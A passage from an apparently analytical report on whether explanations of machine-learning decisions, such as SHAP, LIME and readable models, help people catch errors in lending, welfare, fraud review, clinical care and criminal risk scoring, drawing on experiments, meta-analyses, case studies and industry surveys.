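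The bank also has to set a pass mark. Beating randomly chosen inputs is a low standard for a tool that will explain refusals, because most inputs to a large model have little effect on its output. The bank should also score the tool separately on applicants near the cut-off. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that whoever controls a model can make its explanations look harmless, so a good score is more convincing when an outsider has run the test.

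The letter can also leave out what mattered in the tool's output, because a lender may reduce information about hundreds of inputs to four standard reasons. An accurate tool is little help if that happens. Blattner and Spiess could not test this step because the credit bureau had required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. Their models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a working bank's would.

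Most of these tests change input values in a data file, but an applicant who changes one input in real life may change others too. A tool may correctly show that a smaller credit card balance would lower someone's estimated risk. But if she pays off the card with a personal loan, as Blattner and Spiess note she might, another input gets worse and her estimated risk may barely fall.

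## Experiments with people who receive explanations

A bank that asks a loan officer to review its model's refusals expects her to catch some of the wrong ones. Even an accurate and stable explanation may not help her do that, so researchers have to test explanations on people.

Suppose the model is right in a share $p$ of cases. The officer follows it in a share $a$ of the cases where it is right, and overrules it in a share $r$ of the cases where it is wrong. Her share of correct decisions is

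$$pa + (1 - p)r$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, and a decision-maker follows 90% of its right answers and overrules 40% of its wrong ones, she decides correctly in 80% of cases. If an explanation then makes the model more convincing, she might follow 95% of the right answers but overrule only 25% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy would rise to 81%, although she would catch far fewer of the model's errors. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would count this as a success. Human oversight depends on how often people overrule wrong answers, which many experiments do not report separately.

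### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, ran an experiment on errors in credit decisions (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant imagined applying for a credit card and saw a profile to treat as true, the lender's decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they did not know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

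The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation. The control was a data list, which showed all the inputs available to the algorithm, the average for past applicants and the source of each item, but not how the algorithm used them. The factor list showed only the inputs that the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third explanation added averages and sources to the factor list, and the fourth also stated the exact rule behind the decision.

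Everyone judged the same five decisions in random order. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong for different reasons:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm had counted a debt collection account that, according to the profile, did not exist.
- **Overreliance on one input.** The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
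- **A missing input.** The algorithm ignored an income of £280,000 and refused the applicant over a late payment, slow repayment and heavy use of credit.

The table shows the share of correct judgements with the data list and the change, in percentage points, with each of the others.

| Decision | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
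| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Missing input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at noticing wrong data but much worse at noticing bad logic. The explanations in the last two columns differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding it reduced the share of people who caught the wrong data from 95% to 93%, the share who caught the overreliance from 71% to 59%, and the share who caught the missing input from 36% to 31%.

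Participants who noticed an error also had to give a valid reason for their challenge, because the lender's message said that it would reconsider only for one. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, for wrong data, 69% of successful challengers with the data list and 80% with the factor list picked the right reason from a set of options. Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged at all suggests that about 64% and 76% of participants would have made a valid complaint. For the missing input, the same calculation gives 31% with the data list and only 14% with the combination plus rule. Few people in any group named overreliance correctly, but most of those who challenged that refusal chose the missing-input reason, which is nearly the same complaint.

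Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that people notice errors more easily when they have less to read. The factor list had fewer entries than the data list, which may have made the false debt account easier to spot. If so, the advantage could disappear with an algorithm that considers many inputs.

Their second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. If the rule is to refuse anyone with a debt collection account, for example, a participant can check that the applicant has one, and the refusal then looks right. This could also explain why people who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt more confident but judged worse. They may have mistaken knowing how the algorithm reached its decision for knowing whether the decision was sound.

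The experiment could not test either hypothesis directly, but the effect of the rule fits the second one better. In the overreliance case, stating the rule made the fault easy to see, and fewer people objected.

The data list may have done better partly because it put the applicant's large income next to the average of £43,166 and included a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything listed. The other explanations left out inputs that the algorithm had ignored, so participants had to notice the income in the profile. This cannot explain why adding the rule did harm, since both combined explanations listed the same inputs. But it suggests that a refusal letter should include relevant data that the model did not use.

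The algorithm was a small decision tree, and the explanations described it exactly. The results therefore concern explanations in general and do not test LIME or SHAP, although the factor list resembles their output. The results are also a problem for supporters of inherently interpretable models, because the people who could read the actual rule did worst.

### Confidence, understanding and correct decisions

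Researchers have judged explanations by whether people trust the model, understand it, agree with it or make correct decisions. An explanation can increase one of these outcomes while reducing another, as the FCA results show.

| Outcome | Data list | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude: felt they had enough information | 62% | 78% |
| Attitude: felt confident about disputing a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |
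| Understanding: knew which change would most help a refused applicant | 67% | 85% |
| Understanding: knew how the lender used the algorithm | 46% | 34% |
| Agreement: did not challenge a refusal with faulty logic (average of two) | 36% | 55% |
| Correct decisions: all five cases | 82% | 75% |

A lender would choose the explanation with the rule if it surveyed its customers, but the data list if it counted the errors they caught. People who saw the rule knew better how to get approved next time but were less likely to notice that the refusal was wrong, so the rule helped with recourse but made contestation harder.

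*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that confidence did not track accuracy. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants who believed this should have expected to do much better by copying its answers.

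Clinicians in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* also grew more confident after seeing explanations, but their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not change significantly. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident in some cases and less in others, which suggests that they used the explanations to judge individual predictions. An average across all clinicians would not show this difference.

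### Earlier experiments

Belton and colleagues' results resemble those of an earlier series of experiments on apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some participants could see the formula and others saw only its output. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two inputs or eight. The two versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

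The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms that the model priced much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

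In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. The researchers also measured the weight that people gave to the model's advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's estimate and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $700,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures only agreement with the model, so it is the same whether the advice was good or bad.

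In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the price, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's details had distracted people from the apartment itself. A bank could similarly flag unusual applications, or have officers record their own view before they see the model's prediction.

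Readable models may still help people find faults. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. Readability may help much more when people study a model to find its weaknesses than when they judge one case after another with the formula on the screen.

Data scientists can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and the plots of a generalised additive model, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. A bank therefore cannot assume that its technical staff will interpret explanations correctly for others.

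The best-known experiment with clinicians included deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. The clinicians assessed two cases alone and six with a model's prediction, three of them from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

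The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without any model. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points. Physician's Weekly (2023) reported the results for the biased models.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanation images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave clinicians the clue they needed to detect the bias.

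These clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, whereas the researchers who found that their network responded to the word "portable" were examining a model. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that models could be systematically biased.

### Recent trials on over-reliance

Even experts can rely heavily on bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation tool meant to support oversight would have to counter an effect this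 large.

Fluent explanations may worsen overreliance on AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong. People's overall accuracy did not change.

Experience with AI seems to offer some protection against misleading explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded 76.7% of participants without this experience to trust the AI when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among participants with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they missed more good advice but were much better at telling it from bad. Experience did not protect people from every format, since bar charts still misled 59.0% of the experienced group.

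*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more positive result. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which increased its probability by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. The effect was barely statistically significant. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the loan officer formula, $a$ may have improved while $r$ did not.

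### What the meta-analyses find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines 33 studies from 27 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. People who had both an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who had only the prediction by only 0.09 standard deviations.

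If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no advantage. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports the same pattern among neurosurgeons, who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with an added explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

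Even 0.09 may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from doubts about how they assigned people to groups, but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, which was not statistically significant. Explanations that list influential inputs had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Choosing another kind of explanation is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

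Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for conditions under which explanations help. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In that meta-analysis, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no clear difference.

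Berger and colleagues separated the studies by whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants received both, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the uncertainty range includes no benefit. This estimate is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. No study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

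The idea is plausible because a person who sees outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions. But lending offers poor feedback. A default may come months after the decision, and if the bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. The bank could train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but those include only applicants it approved. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results has better feedback, at least about the patients who have biopsies.

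### When explanations have helped

Some positive results come from experiments that could not have revealed over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

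Other studies did include wrong advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* tested how well people without medical training understood radiology reports. In some cases where the reader and the AI were both wrong, the reader switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, apparently because it made them reconsider their own reasoning.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how well the AI performed. In one of these, clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Trust tended to match performance more closely when explanations were relevant and fitted clinical reasoning, and when clinicians had feedback on the system's performance. Three of the 11 also found problems such as over-reliance,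 particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

Explanations seem to work best when people can check them against something they already know. The clearest example is the wrong data in the FCA experiment, where participants could compare the lender's record with the profile and see that the debt account did not exist. A real applicant could likewise check her recorded income, but she has no comparable way to check a claim that income contributed 0.20 to her estimate.

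It also helps if people know something that the model does not. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were already more accurate than the AI. A loan officer who has seen an applicant's new employment contract may be more accurate than the model on that application. An explanation that lists the data behind the estimate could show her that the model used the old salary. But she has to look for what is missing, and the FCA results suggest that explaining the model's logic can make people less likely to look.

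### Online panels and imaginary cases

In most of these experiments, people judged cases with no real consequences. The FCA's participants earned money for correct answers but did not need the credit card. A real applicant has more reason to challenge a refusal and knows her own finances, though she may also fear annoying the lender or lack the time. The experiment cannot show the net effect of these differences.

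The mix of cases was also unusual, because three of the four refusals were wrong. A participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, close to the best group's average of 82%. Nearly all participants accepted the correct refusal, so they were not using this strategy. But a loan officer may see 20 correct refusals for every wrong one, and rare errors are harder to stay alert for.

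In the cases with faulty logic, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' prediction about an imaginary person. Some participants may reasonably have thought that a lender should refuse someone with a late payment and heavy use of credit, whatever her income. The apartment with three bathrooms had no true price either, although the model's figure was plainly too high.

Experiments with professionals have similar limits. The clinicians in Jabbour's study read about patients whom they could not examine or discuss with colleagues, and the mammography experiment used simulated AI advice that was wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten. Trials inside working organisations avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to run because the correct decision is often unknown.

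A bank could take a middle course and add copies of old cases with known errors to its officers' practice work, showing explanations to only some of the officers. If officers caught 40% of the errors without explanations and 50% with them, the bank would need about 390 judgements of faulty cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, even if the judgements were all independent. With 20 officers across both groups each reviewing one faulty case a week, the test would take about nine months.

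## Deployed systems and the organisations that run them

Staff who use a model every day know their cases better than online participants do, and their decisions affect real people. Explanations might therefore be more useful to them, or they might be less useful because staff are busy and have firm opinions. Only a few researchers have compared staff with and without explanations. One comparison took place in the job centres of a public employment service in the European Union, evidently Portugal's, since the screens were in Portuguese.

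### Job centres with and without SHAP

When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor at the employment service has to judge the risk that they will be out of work for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors an XGBoost model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, 77 counsellors in three job centres saw the rating and the score behind it. Another 79 counsellors in three other centres also saw six inputs chosen by SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the person's predicted risk most. Every counsellor could keep the rating or replace it. In December 2021, the researchers checked who had stayed unemployed.

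Wan and colleagues expected problems where counsellors and the model disagreed about an input, so they looked for such an input. In the centres without SHAP, counsellors tended to lower the ratings of people with a college education, while the model tended to rate them as higher risks. For 5,728 people whom the model had rated high, counsellors who saw SHAP were right less often than those who did not, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six inputs and by 13.9 points when it was.

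The researchers think this happens because a counsellor who sees "college education" listed as a reason for high risk focuses on that and neglects the rest of the file. Most of the extra damage occurred when counsellors changed the model's rating. Those who kept the rating became more confident in it when college education was listed among the reasons.

The comparison has a weakness in its design. Technical limits prevented the team from assigning individual counsellors at random, according to *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, so they assigned whole job centres. People who register at one centre share a local job market, and their results are therefore somewhat alike. The usual correction divides the number of cases by

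$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per centre and $\rho$ is the correlation between people at the same centre. With about 955 cases per centre and a correlation of only 0.01, the 5,728 cases would carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. A difference of eight points between the two groups could then be chance, so the 3.5-point difference shows very little. The additional 10.4 points for college education are harder to dismiss, because a centre with a poor job market would have one for everybody. It would take a difference in graduates' prospects in particular to produce them.

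The pandemic also began halfway through. Final assessments of these high-risk people were about eight points more accurate for those who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019, probably because fewer of them found work. A counsellor who had good reason to lower a graduate's rating in January might have been wrong only because the pandemic hit in March. Wan and colleagues accept that at another time the counsellors' disagreement with the model might have improved decisions. The counsellors never learned how their cases turned out, so they could not tell whether they or the model had been right about graduates.

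### Analysts who review suspicious payments

A large online retailer uses a random forest to score each order for fraud. It automatically approves about 82% of orders and rejects about 3%, and human analysts review most of the rest. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three of these analysts judge past orders on a copy of their normal screen. As at work, they could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw 500 orders under each of seven conditions.

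The researchers measured what the analysts' mistakes would cost. By their estimates, letting through a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times its value, because of card fees, penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a genuine order costs 0.8 times its value, since some customers pay another way and most come back. The share of possible revenue lost is then

$$\frac{3M + 0.8B}{4G}$$

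where $M$ is the value of the fraud that analysts miss, $B$ is the value of the genuine orders they block, and $G$ is the value of all genuine orders. The 4 is there because a satisfied customer's future purchases are worth about three times the present one.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per order | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 | 77% | 49% | 9.5% |
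| Details and score | 51 | 82% | 49% | 8.9% |
| Plus TreeSHAP | 67 | 82% | 38% | 9.7% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter, a similar tool | 66 | 81% | 41% | 10.0% |
| Plus LIME | 58 | 83% | 39% | 11.6% |
| Plus randomly chosen inputs | 56 | 83% | 39% | 9.0% |
| Plus irrelevant inputs | 62 | 81% | 30% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts much faster, and they passed fewer than half as many orders to senior colleagues. Explanations slowed them down again without reducing losses, and randomly chosen inputs did about as well as real explanations. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. LIME also had both the highest accuracy in the table and the largest loss, so a team that measured only accuracy would have reported LIME as a success.

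None of the differences in loss between the real tools and the score alone was statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the tools made no difference. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, so each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The drop in fraud caught, from 49% to about 39%, could be chance, but it could also be a serious harm that the study was too small to confirm. Analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, first with the details, then with the score and then with the explanations, so practice or boredom may have affected the later results.

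An earlier study of the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that the score made them less accurate and that adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half the orders were fraudulent, the analysts could not pass an order on, and the researchers counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions to match the real job, and the benefit disappeared. A bank that tests explanations on its loan officers should likewise keep the normal share of bad refusals among the test cases if it can, even though this makes the test much longer.

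In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look. They asked for a comparison of the highlighted inputs with the company's past decisions and for a rearranged screen that put the relevant details first, not for a better explanation of the model.

### Child welfare and hospitals

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score for each family, which comes without reasons. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers were shown wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the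 family's history.

This shows that staff can catch some errors without explanations, though explanations might still have helped there. A study with no comparison group working without explanations may therefore overstate a tool's benefit by counting errors that staff would have caught anyway. Zytek, Liu and colleagues built an explanation screen for child welfare workers and described it in *Sibyl* (2021). Thirteen experts tried it and gave useful advice on its design, but that cannot establish whether the screen improves decisions about children.

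A study by Lundberg and colleagues, which Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, found that five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. None of them was tested using the model without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* does include that comparison. It reports on an insulin-dosing model installed at Zhongshan Hospital in China in December 2022, where it recommends doses for real patients, with explanations. For the comparison, eight clinicians worked from the records of forty patients and chose doses with no help, with the model's dose, and with the dose and an explanation. Measured against the choices of an expert panel, their decisions improved slightly, but the improvement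 was not statistically significant. With eight clinicians, only a large improvement could have been.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* suggests that this evidence is better than average. The reviewers rated only 8 of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanation images highly for trust and understandability. Such ratings are useful to know before buying the software, but like the fraud analysts' reports of feeling better about their decisions, they don't measure whether decisions improved.

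### COMPAS and the cost of secrecy

In 2016, a parole board in New York State denied release to Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described his case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Rodriguez had a high COMPAS score, and he discovered that one of the answers used to calculate it was wrong. The seller treated the weights as a trade secret, so Rodriguez could not show how much the error had raised his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. He had to go back to the board and argue for his release despite the same faulty score. The board released him in May 2017.

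Rodriguez had the data but no way to recalculate the score with the right answer. The arithmetic he lacked may have been trivial, because the company's own guide for practitioners describes its score for violent reoffending roughly as

$$-w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{violence}) + w_4(\text{education and work}) + w_5(\text{noncompliance})$$

and withholds only the weights. If his score had this form, he could have corrected it with a pencil. No tool for explaining complicated models would have helped him, since he could not run the model at all, and with the weights he would not have needed one.

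Because the workings of COMPAS are secret, prisoners cannot check how many inputs affect their risk scores. Rudin counts more than 130 factors. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, has said that only six inputs affect the risk score and that most of the items on its questionnaire concern a person's needs. The number of inputs affects how likely a score is to contain an error like the one Rodriguez found. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 6% of scores based on six entries would contain an error, compared with the 73% mentioned earlier for 130 entries.

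The dispute over ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores also arose because its journalists had no access to the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that the scores fall with age along a curve, whereas ProPublica had assumed a straight line.

This can produce an apparent effect of race even when the score does not use race. For example, suppose that a score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 4 at 30 and 2 at 40. Half of one group is aged 20 and half 40, and everyone in another group is 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, but their average scores are 5 and 4. A straight line in age cannot account for this gap, so the fitted formula adds a point for belonging to the first group.

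Once they allowed for the curve, Rudin and her colleagues found little sign that race mattered except through age and criminal history. But they were guessing at the formula from its outputs, and a team with different assumptions might reach a different answer. Publishing the weights would quickly settle the question.

Anyone with the scores and the later records can check ProPublica's better-known finding without knowing the formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend in the following two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, which is also largely true. The argument since then has been about which kind of equality a court should want, and an explanation of individual scores could not resolve that.

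### A fault that explanations exposed and one that a readable model did not

ProPublica could study COMPAS because a Florida sheriff's office had to release thousands of scores under public records law. Nobody can make a similar request to a private lender, so the failures that become public come mostly from courts and public agencies in places where journalists can get the records. These cases prove that certain failures can happen, but counting them would not show how often they do. Reports of successes have the opposite bias, because they usually come from the organisation that caught its own fault.

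Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with great accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) and used tools that highlight the influential parts of an image. The tools highlighted the lungs, but also text markers and the edges of the picture. The researchers suspected that a network could do well by recognising where an image came from, because the usual training data took images of infected patients and of healthy ones from different collections. Accuracy fell sharply when they tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals.

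Here the explanations helped experts who were looking for problems identify a possible fault, which a separate test confirmed. This is only loosely a case of preventing harm, because the networks were research models that no hospital was about to rely on. A hospital could also have discovered that the network failed by testing it on other hospitals' images, without using the explanations, but it would not have learned why.

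Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, a project that Guo, Geiger and Braun followed in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose curves anyone on the team could read, and left out nationality and gender. A test before launch still showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data and the gap shrank. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city then abandoned it.

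Each curve in such a model shows how one input affects the score. The fault was in the finished model's error rates for each group, which depend on how all the inputs are distributed among the people who apply. Both times, the team found the fault by counting errors. The model's readability did not hinder that count but could not replace it, and the same would be true of SHAP values added to a black box. The pilot also helped, because a city that had launched the model everywhere after the first correction might have taken years to notice the fault.

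### What financial firms know about their models

Whether anyone counts errors depends on the organisation's staff, its access to the model and its willingness to look for them. The most recent figures on this come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives more of the survey's results on outside suppliers.

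| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| The same, among systems that firms rate as highly important | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn that different firms answered in each year, so the changes are only a rough guide. In 2026, 77% of the firms that answered said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% said so of systems they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied instead on assurances and contracts from the supplier. Bought systems make up more than half of those that matter most to these firms.

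The Bank of England had asked firms more directly how well they understood the AI they used in the survey two years earlier, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). 46% said they had only a partial understanding, and 34% claimed a complete one. Some of the 34% must have been using "complete" loosely, since 32% of the uses that firms reported involved boosted trees, which nobody can read in full.

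In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI used some method to explain it. The most common were rankings of input importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%, and over half of firms used three or more methods. This resembles the portfolio of methods that the ICO recommends, but a firm could report using SHAP whether it explained every refusal that way or had run SHAP once on a single model. The figures also do not show who read the explanations or whether anyone had tested them.

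A supplier's claims about performance can be badly wrong even for a simple model. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alarm from Epic, a company that makes medical records software. The alarm used a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept the details private and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The alarm missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all hospital patients. The test required the alarm's outputs, the hospital's own patient records and staff time to compare them, but not the formula or an explanation tool.

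Many financial firms may not make that comparison. According to DIGIT, 94% of those that completed the full survey had firm-wide policies or principles on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Wraight reports that 54% had difficulty applying their usual principles for managing model risk to suppliers' models. A witness told the UK Parliament that a survey of firms suggested management understanding was "imperfect at the moment".

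The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the faults as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA's examples are more reliable than firms' own answers because someone outside the firm has looked. However, they are not a representative sample, since firms volunteer for testing programmes and supervisors go where they expect problems.

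### What bankers say they would accept

The results were worse in a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which the research business FT Longitude carried out in June and July 2026. SAS and Microsoft sponsored it, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% would be willing to use a black box if it performed better than an explainable alternative. Only 18% said that their bank had fully working governance of its AI models, 26% had no dedicated policy on the risks of AI models, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits.

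Both sponsors sell to banks, and SAS sells software for managing models and their risks, so it benefits from a finding that banks badly need better governance. The figures may still be right, but the sponsors could choose the questions, and even a bank with decent controls might not claim to meet the standard of "fully operational, embedded". The figure of 42% without an off switch is more useful, because an off switch either exists or doesn't. It also bears directly on the examiners' idea that a bank should be able to suspend a system and use another process.

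The 63% is harder to interpret because the question set better "performance, returns or liquidity" against transparency without saying how much better or for which decisions. A banker might accept an opaque model for forecasting cash needs but refuse one for mortgages. The answer does suggest that these bankers would not treat explainability as a fixed requirement, and that someone else would have to insist on it for refused applicants to get reasons.

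### Who uses the explanations

Interviews show better than surveys how firms use explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most of the explanation tools in use served the engineers who had built the models, and they used them mainly to find faults. People affected by the decisions seldom saw an explanation. The organisations were not chosen at random, and the balance may have shifted in the six years since. Still, it is sensible for the tools to serve mainly engineers, because an engineer can check a rough explanation and an applicant usually cannot.

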